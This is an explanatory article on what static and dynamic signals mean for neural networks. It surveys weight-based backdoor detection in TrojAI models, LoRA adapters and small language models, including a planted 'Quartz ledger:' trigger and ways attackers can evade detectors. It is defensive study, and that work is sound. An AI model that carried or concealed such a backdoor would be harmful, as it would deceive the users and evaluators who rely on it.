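# Static and dynamic signals in neural networks: where the line falls and why it matters

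## What do "static" and "dynamic" mean, and what counts as running a neural network?

In software engineering, static analysis means examining a program without executing it, and dynamic analysis means executing the program on particular inputs and observing the result. For example, a compiler performs static analysis when it rejects a program because one line adds a number to a word, while a tester who runs a program and watches it crash is performing dynamic analysis.

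Neural networks are programs too, although nobody writes their inner rules by hand. Researchers who look for misbehaviour in them may study the numbers that make up the network, the values that arise inside it while it works, stored records of its outputs, or the reasoning text that some language models write before an answer. Any such measurement or record is a signal when someone uses it as evidence of how a model behaves. The words "static" and "dynamic" do not carry over neatly to signals, because "static" has at least three meanings, and each sorts the signals differently.

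### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network consists of many simple processing units, or "neurons", arranged in layers. Information flows from one layer to the next through connections between neurons, and the strength of each connection is called its "weight" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network more exactly, as a graph. Each node takes numbers from the nodes before it, applies an operation and passes on the result, so the graph computes a function from one list of numbers to another. The two main kinds of operation are affine operations and activation functions. An affine operation multiplies its inputs by constants and adds a constant, as in 2x + 1. An activation function is a nonlinear function applied to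 the result. A very popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), turning negative numbers into zero and leaving positive numbers unchanged. Albarghouthi's smallest example combines the two operations into max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 7 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −2.

The constants in these operations are the weights. (Engineers often call the added constants "biases", but they count as weights here because training sets them in the same way.) A forward pass is one run of the network from an input to its output, and activations are the intermediate values it computes along the way. The weights are stored in a file even when nobody is using the network, whereas activations arise only when it runs on a particular input.

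A network small enough to work through by hand makes the difference visible. It takes two numbers and computes

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 − x2 + 5·max(0, x1 + x2 − 10).

Its weights are 2 and −1 on the direct connections from input to output, 1, 1 and −10 inside the ReLU, and 5 on the connection that leaves the ReLU. Four forward passes give these values:

| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 − 10 | After the ReLU | Output |
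|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 7) | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (8, 6) | 4 | 4 | 30 |

The two middle columns hold activations. The last term of f is zero unless the inputs sum to more than 10, so anyone who tried only the first three inputs would think f was just 2·x1 − x2. A backdoor works the same way on a far larger scale. It is a behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

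One forward pass of a language model produces only a set of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Albarghouthi points out that even in networks with apparent loops, the input's length determines how many times they repeat, so an analyst can work out the number of steps without running the network. But the outer loop that generates text usually ends when the model produces an end marker, and nobody can tell in advance when that will happen.

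### Static and dynamic analysis in Ernst's account

*Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) sets out the common comparison between the two kinds of program analysis. Static analysis means examining a program's code and reasoning about all the behaviours that might arise when it runs. There may be infinitely many, so the analyst works with an abstraction, a simplified description of the program's state that leaves out some information.

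Suppose an analyst of the small network tracks only signs. If x1 is positive and x2 is negative, then 2·x1 and −x2 are both positive and the ReLU term is zero or positive, so the output is positive. This conclusion covers infinitely many inputs, and the analyst tried none of them. If both inputs are positive and equal, the output is again always positive, because 2·x1 − x2 reduces to x1. But the signs do not record that the inputs are equal, so the analyst has only one positive number minus another and must conclude that the result may have any sign.

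The example shows the two properties that Ernst's comparison is based on, soundness and precision. An analysis is sound if its conclusions hold for every input in the stated range, and the sign analysis is sound in both cases. An analysis is more precise the less it allows for behaviour that never occurs, and the sign analysis is imprecise in the second case. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2015) explains how the two properties are linked. To remain tractable, a sound analysis computes an overapproximation, which includes some behaviours that no execution shows. Ernst's own example is a function that returns the absolute value of its argument. A cautious static analysis might establish only that the function returns a non-negative value, or merely that it returns a number. Both conclusions are true but weaker than they could be.

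Dynamic analysis, by contrast, needs no approximation, because the analyst executes the program and sees exactly which path it took, what values it computed and how much time and memory it used. But the results may not generalise, since the inputs in a test suite aren't guaranteed to be typical of all the inputs the program will receive. Ernst adds that results from a badly chosen suite reflect properties of the suite, and that it can be hard to tell these from properties of the program. For example, the rule 2·x1 − x2 fits the first three rows of the table perfectly because of the choice of inputs.

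Static and dynamic analysis can nevertheless check the same program for the same errors. Ernst compares two tools, Purify and LCLint, that both look for memory leaks and uses of memory that has already been freed. Purify attaches a two-bit code to each byte of memory and checks it while the program runs. LCLint uses essentially identical rules to trace much the same states through the source code without running it.

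Ernst uses cases like this to make a stronger claim, that static and dynamic analysis are duals. Each can directly consider only a subset of the possible executions. In generalising beyond that subset, dynamic analysis loses soundness and static analysis loses precision. In principle, a dynamic analysis could be sound if it tried every possible input, and a static analysis could be perfectly precise if it tracked every possible state in full. But either would exhaust the available resources for any program of interest. If the inputs to f are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a tester can run all 121 pairs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens.

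The claim is slightly at odds with the description of static analysis as reasoning over all behaviours, a tension Ernst addresses only in passing. Some static tools follow each loop zero times or once and do not examine further repetitions. Such a tool can assume the worst about the executions it skipped, which preserves soundness, or ignore them, which does not. Ernst treats that choice as independent of the static–dynamic distinction, so either kind of method can be sound or unsound.

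Møller and Schwartzbach explain in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software must generally approximate, because all interesting questions about the behaviour of programs in common languages are undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly in every case. A forward pass ends after a known number of steps, so for a single pass the difficulty lies more in the number of cases than in undecidability. Working tools, however, often give up soundness as well as precision. *In Defense of Soundiness* reports unsoundness everywhere among practical tools that analyse whole programs, and describes soundness as something that engineers trade against other goals. A speaker at the programming conference SPLASH in 2016 went further and held that no practical static framework is sound on real programs. The speaker also noted that static and dynamic analysis researchers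 use "sound" differently. A sound static analysis catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis is typically one that warns only of true bugs. The static meaning is the relevant one for claims about inputs that nobody has tried.

### What counts as running

"Without executing the program" is a less clear test than it sounds, because static analysts often describe their work as a kind of execution. Ernst (2018), in lecture slides also called *Static and dynamic analysis*, rules out execution but then describes the analyst as "running" the program over the abstract state (the quotation marks are Ernst's). Albarghouthi writes of executing a neural network on an infinite set of inputs at once. The sign analysis above went through f one operation at a time, in the same order as a forward pass.

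The difference is in what passes through the operations. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) formalizes this by giving each network operator, like each statement in an ordinary program, a concrete version F : C → C, which maps actual states to actual states, and an abstract version F# : A → A, which maps descriptions to descriptions. A function α maps a concrete state to its description, and γ maps a description back to everything it covers. Soundness requires c ⊑ γ(α(c)) for every concrete state c, meaning that the description of a state must cover at least that state. For example, the description "positive" covers 3 and every other positive number.

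A network counts as run when its operations act on the values of a particular input and produce that input's activations. Working out f(3, 4) with a pencil is a run, since the definition doesn't depend on the machinery. Multiplying two weight matrices together involves no input, so it isn't a run, however much computation it takes. The distinction blurs when an abstract calculation uses a description of possible inputs so narrow that only one input fits it. The calculation is then an ordinary forward pass, though few methods come close to this case.

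### Two other senses of "static"

In another branch of computer science the same pair of words has to do with timing. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, study programs whose inputs arrive in two stages, and they call the data known at stage one static and the data known at stage two dynamic. A partial evaluator takes a program p and its static input in1, carries out the calculations that depend on in1 alone, and generates code for the rest. The result is a specialised program that needs only the remaining input in2. If ⟦p⟧ stands for what program p computes and mix is the partial evaluator, the defining equation is

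⟦p⟧ [in1, in2] = ⟦ ⟦mix⟧ [p, in1] ⟧ in2.

Both sides give the same answer, but the right-hand side does part of the computation early. In the book's example, a general program computes x to the power n. Once n is known to be 5, the partial evaluator can evaluate every test on n and leave the short program x·(x²)². Knowing x but not n wouldn't help much, because n determines which steps the program takes. Partial evaluation is meant to save time, and it is worthwhile when the static input changes less often than the dynamic one.

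The same can be done to f. If x2 is fixed at 4, what remains is

f(x1, 4) = 2·x1 − 4 + 5·max(0, x1 − 6),

a function of x1 alone. Here x2 is static and x1 is dynamic. Whether anything has been executed is beside the point, and in fact Jones and colleagues describe partial evaluation as a mixture of execution and code generation. If both inputs are fixed, at 3 and 4, the partial evaluator can do the whole calculation in advance and leave the constant 2. Everything is then static in the sense of partial evaluation, and yet a forward pass has taken place, so in Ernst's sense the evidence is dynamic. Probe inputs, which an examiner chooses in advance and gives to a model in order to study it, fall into exactly this gap.

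In the timing sense, whether something is static or dynamic also depends on which stage we consider. Weights change throughout training but are fixed by the time an ordinary deployed model receives a question, so they are dynamic data during training and static data when the model answers.

Finally, in everyday speech, something is static when it no longer changes. The data on an aircraft's flight recorder is static in this sense once the aircraft has landed, although every entry came from the flight. A stored log of a network's outputs is also static in this sense, although running the network produced it.

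### Three questions to put to a signal

Since these senses come apart, calling a signal "static" settles very little. It helps to replace the one word with three questions:

1. Was the model run?
2. Were the inputs fixed in advance?
3. Does the conclusion cover inputs that nobody tried?

The answers do not follow from one another. An analyst who reads the formula for f and concludes that the last term is zero whenever x1 + x2 is at most 10 has reached a conclusion about every input in that range without running the model or using any inputs. Another analyst may see that the last term has the largest positive weight and guess that f usually gives large outputs. That analyst has not run the model either, but the guess is not reliable for any set of inputs. A tester may write down three inputs before running f on them, and an operator may record what f does with whatever users type. Only the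 tester has fixed the inputs in advance, but both have run the model, and neither has evidence about untried inputs beyond what they can argue from the sample. A tester who runs f on all 121 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has a conclusion that holds for all of them, because every pair has been tried.

The terms white-box and black-box, which are easy to confuse with static and dynamic, describe how much access someone has to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query a system and analyse its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the inside, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access covers the full system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in one number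 would alter the output), and allows further training. The paper uses a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

White-box access thus includes both weights, which an auditor can read without running the model, and activations, which exist only because someone ran it. An auditor who can only query the model can gather only dynamic evidence from it, which Casper and colleagues compare to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. But knowing what an auditor had access to doesn't show how they produced a given finding, since an auditor with white-box access can still choose only to test the model, and one with grey-box access may see activations but never weights.

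### What the program is

A finding about a program is useful only if we know which program it concerns. For ordinary software, that usually means the source code. A neural network has two parts, a file of weights and the inference code that reads the file and carries out the operations. These parts can be compared to a program and its interpreter. An interpreter executes another program on that program's input, which Jones and colleagues, in their work on partial evaluation, write as ⟦int⟧ [source, d]. In this comparison, the inference code corresponds to the interpreter int, the weights to the source program, and the user's text to the data d.

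Neither part determines behaviour alone. Suppose someone keeps the six weights of f but replaces the inference code with a version that leaves out the ReLU and passes its input through unchanged. The network now computes 7·x1 + 4·x2 − 50, so the input (3, 4) gives −13 instead of 2, even though the weights file is the same.

Deployed products contain more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from the AI system built around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system may also include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", additional software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. A system can block a harmful answer that its model would produce, and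 it can also make a harmless-looking model harmful by giving it tools to act in new ways. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only black-box access to the whole system cannot study its filters separately.

System prompts, memory and adapters deserve particular attention because they are easy to swap. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text. Memory here means notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to the input. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a trained model's calculation itself, often for one customer or task. If an adapter adds −5 to the last weight of f, the hidden term disappears, and an analyst who reads only the original file will report a behaviour that the deployed version does not have. An adapter could as easily add a term that the original lacks.

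System prompts and memory leave the weights alone and reach the model as input. For the user, though, they behave like part of the program. Let the operator of f choose x2 and let the user choose x1. With x2 at 4, the last term wakes when x1 exceeds 6. If the operator changes x2 to 9, the user faces

f(x1, 9) = 2·x1 − 9 + 5·max(0, x1 − 1),

and the last term wakes as soon as x1 exceeds 1. Someone who tested f up to x1 = 5 under the old setting found nothing, and would find the hidden behaviour at once under the new one. It is legitimate to count the system prompt as part of the program or as part of the input, provided that the finding states which. "This model never does that" and "this model never does that with this system prompt" are different claims, and the evidence for the narrower one is much easier to get.

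### Why a finding belongs to a frozen version

Findings from reading a model's weights are no more durable than findings from testing it, though they can seem to reveal the model's nature. An update to the weights can make either kind false. Suppose an update to f changes the weight −10 to −4. The old weights correctly implied that the last term contributes nothing for sums up to 10, but this is no longer true, and the input (3, 4) now gives 17.

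Most current practice avoids the difficulty by keeping the model fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Conversations with users do not change the weights. Developers may use feedback from those conversations to train a new version, but they do this in a separate phase, and evaluators can then test the new version as another fixed model. An evaluation remains valid until the next such update. Companies disclose little about how often they make these updates, so outsiders largely have to trust them about the timing.

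Memory and document retrieval fit this arrangement as far as the weights go. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks the name up in its context and its weights don't change, so a harmful document can simply be deleted. Continual learning would break the arrangement because the weights would change while people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns to refuse less over thousands of conversations, without anyone attacking it or deciding on the change. After six months, the evaluation report no longer describes the model in use.

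The essay considers whether examining the internals of a model that keeps learning could help, for instance by checking after each update that the mechanisms behind its refusals are still in place. This might take less work than repeating a full set of tests, and it might give earlier warning. But present methods for mapping a network's internal structure also assume that the network isn't changing, and the essay treats tracking that structure during learning as an open research problem. In January 2026 its author thought that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still some way off. Until it does, anyone who reports a static or dynamic finding can at least name the exact weights, inference code and surrounding settings it applies to.

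## What can be read from the weights without running the model?

The weights are the clearest static signal, because an examiner can study them without giving the model any input. The network f has only six weights, and reading them was enough to find its hidden term. A language model has billions, too many for anyone to read one by one.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. Some compute statistics from the weights and check whether a suspect model resembles known bad models. Others try to work out what a particular group of weights computes. Most tests of either approach use backdoors, because a researcher who plants a backdoor knows the right answer.

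### Statistics of the weights

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Each round of TrojAI covered a different kind of model. Evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, gave competing teams a labelled set of them, and scored each team's detector on models they had held back.

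One team summarized the weights of each layer as a list of moments, norms and singular values. Moments describe how the weights are distributed, and include the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its extremes are). Norms measure the overall size of the weights. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Singular values are the fixed amounts by which a matrix stretches or shrinks its input along certain perpendicular directions.

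Two matrices of the same size by one measure can differ a great deal by another:

A = [3 0; 0 4]  and  B = [5 0; 0 0]

Suppose two 2×2 matrices, A and B, both have a Frobenius norm of 5. A has singular values of 4 and 3, so it responds to inputs in every direction. B has singular values of 5 and 0, so it responds strongly to one direction and maps the perpendicular direction to zero.

The team fed such features, together with simpler ones like the minimum, maximum and median, to a classifier such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The classifier learned from the labelled models which combinations of features go with a backdoor, so the team didn't have to explain in advance why a backdoor should raise the kurtosis of a particular layer.

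A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, started from an explanation of how a backdoor changes the weights. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class, and in most common designs it multiplies that row by features that a ReLU has made non-negative. Some backdoors send any image with the trigger to a single target class. To do so, the network must raise that class's score whatever else the image contains, so the class's row accumulates positive weights. The team therefore summed each row and looked for an outlier using Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If five classes had row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.2, the gap would be 2.0 and the range 2.3, so Q would be 0.87. A clear outlier also identifies the attacker's target class. But row sums vary naturally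 between architectures and datasets, so even this test benefits from a threshold set using models known to be clean or backdoored.

Reese and colleagues score detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table below shows the results for the classifier trained on weight statistics. The last column gives cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better.

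| Round | What the models did | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning (agents trained by reward) | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

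Assigning every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would give a cross-entropy of about 0.69. In round 18 the weight statistics did worse than that, so their probabilities were misleading even though their ranking of the models carried some information. Detection had been almost perfect in two earlier rounds of malware detectors, so success on one batch of models may not carry over to the next batch of the same kind.

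Detection also became less accurate when the team used larger models with the same dataset and trigger type. Reese and colleagues think the cause is spare capacity. A small network needs most of its weights for its ordinary task, so a backdoor requires large, conspicuous changes, while a large network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes. They caution that a shortage of example models may explain part of the decline, because larger models yield more features and a classifier with more features needs more examples to learn from. Different architectures also aren't strictly comparable. Overall, they still judge that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones.

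### A classifier over the weights themselves

Summary statistics discard most of the information in a model's weight file. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead used individual weights to test whether a linear boundary could separate clean models from backdoored ones.

Huster and colleagues first checked whether a simpler method would be enough. Among image classifiers from TrojAI's round 11, backdoored models did not have larger weights than clean ones, even though a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger. The Frobenius norms of the two groups overlapped so much that a threshold on the average norm was right only half the time. A random forest that used the norm of each tensor separately (a tensor is a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) reached 64% accuracy, so the norms did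 contain some information about backdoors, but the researchers had no good explanation for why.

Their own detector needs a set of labelled clean and backdoored models with the same architecture. In its basic form it has five steps:

1. Subtract a reference model. Most TrojAI models came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. Subtracting the weights of the common starting model leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made.
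2. Normalise. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its values, so that differences in scale between models matter less.
3. Select tensors. Fit a classifier to each tensor alone, test it on models left out of the fitting, and keep the 25 tensors that do best. Otherwise an embedding table with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with only 64.
4. Select weights. For each position k, measure how well the weight at that position separates the two groups by itself, using σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|, and keep the 1,000 positions with the highest values. The absolute value is there because a weight that is consistently lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is consistently higher.
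5. Fit a logistic regression. It estimates the probability of a backdoor as 1/(1 + e^−(w·t + b)), where t is the list of 1,000 selected values, and w and b are constants learned from the labelled models.

Huster and colleagues found that the first step, subtracting the same numbers from every model, made the detector more robust, particularly in combination with normalisation. They acknowledge that it shouldn't help in theory, because moving all the models by the same amount can't create a linear boundary where none existed. One likely reason it does help is that normalisation then divides by the spread of the changes. Without subtraction, the weights that all the models share would dominate the calculation.

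The basic detector, with no tailoring to the task, reached an AUC of 0.96 in round 10, 0.99 in round 11, 1.00 in round 14, 0.97 in round 15 and 0.89 in round 16. These rounds covered images, text and reinforcement learning.

### The arbitrary order of hidden units

The fourth step assumes that position k means the same thing in every model. This often fails, because the units inside a network have no natural order. Consider a network with two hidden units:

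g(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, x − 4).

Its file might list the added constants as (−1, −4) and the output weights as (2, 3). Another training run could just as easily produce (−4, −1) and (3, 2), which is the same function with the units swapped. A layer of 64 units has about 10^89 possible orders, and when training starts from random weights, no order is more likely than another.

Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the values in each tensor from lowest to highest, so that position k holds the kth smallest value. Both versions of g then give the lists (−4, −1) and (2, 3). But sorting loses track of which weights are connected. The network 3·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 4) gives the same two lists, yet at x = 2 it outputs 3, while g outputs 2.

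Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the models began. Huster and colleagues compared the detector with and without sorting on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which started from random weights, and on TrojAI models fine-tuned from a common ancestor:

| Networks | Starting point | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
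| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuned models probably inherit a common order from their ancestor, in which case sorting discards useful information. The pattern has exceptions. The CIFAR-100 networks and the reinforcement-learning agents of round 14 also began with random weights, but they needed no sorting. On the official test models of round 11, the detector scored 0.99 with and without sorting.

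Reordering matters for security as well, because an attacker can shuffle the units of a backdoored model without changing what it does. Another TrojAI team, at SRI International, therefore built classifiers whose output doesn't depend on the order of the units. On a set of malware detectors, a version that took in whole weight matrices had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that used only histograms of the weights and singular values. But when processing whole matrices, the intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit into 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

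### Dependence on labelled models

A learned detector can recognise only the kinds of difference that appeared in its examples. In round 13, the training and test models had different distributions and triggers, and the linear classifier's AUC fell to 0.52, or 0.53 with sorting. The only entry to score above 0.8 in that round used a form of trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger by running the model.

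Some mismatches do less harm. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using a checkerboard pattern as the trigger in some and a watermark in others. They trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0. So the detector can work on an unfamiliar trigger when the networks are otherwise alike, but these results don't provide a general way to predict which differences will make it fail.

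The method also generally needs about 50 labelled models. Round 9 had nine combinations of task and architecture, with only about 23 models for each, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added models from the test set to the training data, the average AUC on the remaining models was 0.77. On the hardest task, question answering, detection worked better for two simpler language models than for the more complex RoBERTa, which fits the spare-capacity explanation.

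These requirements limit who can use the method. Someone who checks many fine-tuned versions of the same base model can produce clean and backdoored examples for comparison. But someone with a single large model trained from scratch usually can't, because each example would require another training run of similar size. Even a successful detector gives only a probability. Reese and colleagues point out that it doesn't reveal the trigger or provide any other explicit evidence of a backdoor, so tampering is hard to prove.

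### Tests on language models

Two tests from 2026 simplified the problem by examining adapters instead of whole language models. The adapters used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and stores the change to it, ΔW, as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 holds about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so it is practical to train hundreds of adapters. An adapter is also already a difference from a known base model, so researchers don't have to subtract the base weights to see what training changed.

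In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied adapters for three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They took the four matrices of one attention layer, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on information from others. For each matrix, they computed five numbers from ΔW: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the kurtosis, the largest singular value's share of the total, and the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate. The share is 4/7, or 0.57, for the matrix A above and 1 for B. They hypothesized that a backdoored update would be more concentrated, as B is, because a backdoor links a trigger to a response in a simple way.

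A logistic regression on these 20 numbers classified every test adapter correctly for all three base models. No single number would have been enough. The Frobenius norm alone had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, which matches the weak result for norms in image classifiers, and the most informative number differed between base models.

But the perfect score came under favourable conditions. For each base model, the detector needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration. The calibration and test adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the detector. Each test set also contained only 50 clean adapters, so zero false alarms is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, scanning 100,000 clean adapters on a public site would produce almost 6,000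 false alarms.

The other test shows that such a result may not hold for a larger model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much the Frobenius norm, adjusted for matrix size, varied across the matrices of an adapter. For adapters to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.65, and no similar measure exceeded 0.70. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the amount of poisoned data did. The larger model had only 4 clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones, so an AUC of 0.65 means that the detector correctly ranked about 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter. The sample is too small to give a precise AUC, but the result is hard to reconcile with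 perfect separation.

Thresholds did not carry over between adapters of different rank either, even with the same base model. The threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle notes that the adapter's configuration file gives the rank, so an examiner can set a separate threshold for each rank. A change of base model is harder to correct for. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the measure that had worked on the small Qwen model scored 0.56, while the average of the norms scored 1.000.

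### Reading what the weights compute

An examiner who understands what the weights compute doesn't need to have seen other backdoored models. The easiest weights to interpret are those closest to the text. A language model has an embedding matrix, E, with a row of numbers for each token. Another matrix, the unembedding U, turns the model's final internal values into a score for each possible next token. The simplest language model has nothing between these two matrices, so the product E·U gives the score of every next token after every current token.

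Take a vocabulary of three tokens. Let the rows of E be (2, 0) for "New", (0, 1) for "York" and (0, −1) for "rain", and let the columns of U, in the same order, be (−1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). Multiplying the matrices gives this table:

| Current token | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Score for "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| York | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| rain | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The examiner can tell from the weights alone that the model will predict "York" after "New". In a model this small, each row also equals the output of a forward pass on that row's token, so reading the weights gives the same results as running the model on every token.

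They come apart once the model has attention. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with defining tables of this kind for the attention parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Suppose that a model has a single attention unit, or head, and leave out the rescaling steps found in real models. Two further weight matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information the head passes on, and V = E·W_V·W_O·U is a table of its possible effects. For a prompt with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the head adds

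a₁·V[t₁, j] + a₂·V[t₂, j] + …

to the score of the next token j. The shares a₁, a₂ and so on are never negative and add up to 1. They show how much attention the head pays to each token, and they depend on the whole prompt, so they exist only when the model runs. The table V comes from the weights alone.

This is enough to support some conclusions that hold for every prompt, a guarantee that no learned signature gives. For example, a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so if the largest entry in V's column for the token "HACKED" is 1.5, this head can never add more than 1.5 to that token's score.

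But exact multiplication doesn't get far into a large language model, because the model has nonlinear operations between its many layers, and weight matrices can't be multiplied through them. By the twelfth layer, the earlier layers have transformed a token's embedding into different numbers. The evidence on what can still be read is mixed. According to Khilar, Dar and colleagues translated weights into tokens and found that the translations made sense for matrices that read a token's representation, but not for those that write the output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, however, found the backdoor's output word near the top of such a translation of an output matrix when 5% of the training data was poisoned, though rarely when only 1% was.

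Khilar uses these ideas to look for the trigger itself. In the experiments, a small language model answers questions about capital cities. When the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The examiner has the suspect model, its base model, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, but no backdoored examples.

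The method subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's to get the change ΔW in each matrix it examines. For every token in the vocabulary, it computes the length of ΔW·x, where x represents the token at that layer. A large result means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. To obtain x, Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token after a few neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year". On twelve models whose makers had kept the backdoor out of the earliest layers, this choice of x found the trigger in all twelve, while using the token's embedding at every layer found it in eight. The suspect never runs, so the evidence about it is static, although the method relies on dynamic evidence about the base model.

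The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes

z = (score − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

for each token. A token that scores 3.0 where clean models average 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gets a z of only 0.2. A token that scores 1.0 where they average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gets a z of 8. In a comparison on three backdoors, the method found a trigger token in all three with this step and in none without it.

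For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted as the main test, across two model families. A word like this is much more useful to an examiner than a probability, because the examiner could soon confirm the backdoor by trying likely completions.

But no model in these tests had more than half a billion parameters, and all of them learned the same artificial task. Khilar also kept the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning. This made detection harder in one respect, because a trigger can otherwise show up as an unusual change in its own row of the embedding table. An attacker who knows the scoring rule can defeat it, and cryptographers have designed backdoors for certain networks that no efficient examination of the weights can detect.

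An examiner can get the right answer from the weights without finding the ones responsible for the backdoor. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor no longer worked at all, but the method still ranked the old trigger first. Weights can preserve a trace of what a model was trained to do after it has stopped doing it, so an examiner has to run the model to find out whether the trigger still works.

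## Are activations on fixed probe inputs static or dynamic?

An examiner can choose a set of probe inputs, run every model on the same set, and record the activations. (Probe inputs are unrelated to linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, often to monitor inputs from live use.) Activations on fixed probe inputs are the hardest signal to classify as static or dynamic, because there is a good argument for each label.

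The argument for calling these activations dynamic is that obtaining them requires a forward pass. Ernst's warning about test suites also applies, because the results may reflect the choice of probes as much as the model, and a model that recognised the probes could behave differently on other inputs.

The argument for calling these activations static is that the inputs never change. Activations depend on the weights θ and the probe inputs P, so we can write them as A(θ, P). Once P is fixed, the activations are a function of the weights alone, just as the Frobenius norm is. An examiner can compute them before deployment, and nothing users do later will alter them, so they describe the model rather than any particular use of it.

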